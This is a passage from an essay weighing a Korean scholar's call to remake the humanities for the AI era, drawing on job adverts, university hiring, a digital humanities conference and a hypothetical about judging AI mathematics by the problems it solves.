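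It is also not the kind of revival Kim wants. The people in the bookshop wanted help with how to live, which fits his account of what the humanities are for. But they were looking for it in Seneca and Schopenhauer, who belong to the humanities of texts that he wants to leave behind, and none of them mentioned wanting to learn statistics.

University hiring is more encouraging for his reform. In October 2026 Kyung Hee, where Kim works, advertised for a scholar of classical Korean literature who could also do applied and cross-disciplinary work, and for a specialist in Japanese linguistics with skills in AI and language data. In September Inha University had advertised a post in Chinese studies that combined classical stories with digital methods. Both universities' notices appeared on the website of the Korean Association for Digital Humanities. They show that a few departments now want the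 mixture Kim recommended, but not how common such jobs are, because a digital humanities association naturally publicises digital posts.

Korea University has put money into the humanities more broadly. According to The Korea Times' *Why Korea University is nurturing critical thinkers to prepare for AI era* (2026), it hired about 100 people in the humanities and social sciences over three years and began work on a new humanities building, the first at a major Korean university since 2012. The university justifies the spending by saying that AI cannot replace the study of humanity. Kim would welcome the money, but the new staff could go on teaching literature, history and philosophy as before.

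Scholars have not settled what the new teaching should aim at, either. Park So-jeong (2026), a philosopher at Sungkyunkwan University, wrote in the newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo* about an international digital humanities conference in Daejeon that July. Participants debated whether to turn students into digital humanists or give them skills for the job market, then discussed how technology and the humanities might be connected at all. The headline of Park's article gives her own answer, which is to teach the pleasure of thinking. Kim promised useful skills for employers and a better life for everyone else, and participants were still discussing how to fit such aims into one course.

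Even a well-designed course may leave some judgements to specialists. Suppose an AI company measures its models by how many famous mathematical problems they solve. A mathematician could object that the goal is understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. A proof that nobody understands can settle whether a theorem is true but give mathematicians little they can use elsewhere.

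This is the kind of judgement Kim says AI needs, and the mathematician could make it without a philosopher's help. Kim could answer that his new liberal arts include arithmetic and geometry, so the mathematician counts as a humanist too. But people learn what mathematics is for by specialising in it, and a student with expanded literacy would probably just be impressed by the proofs.
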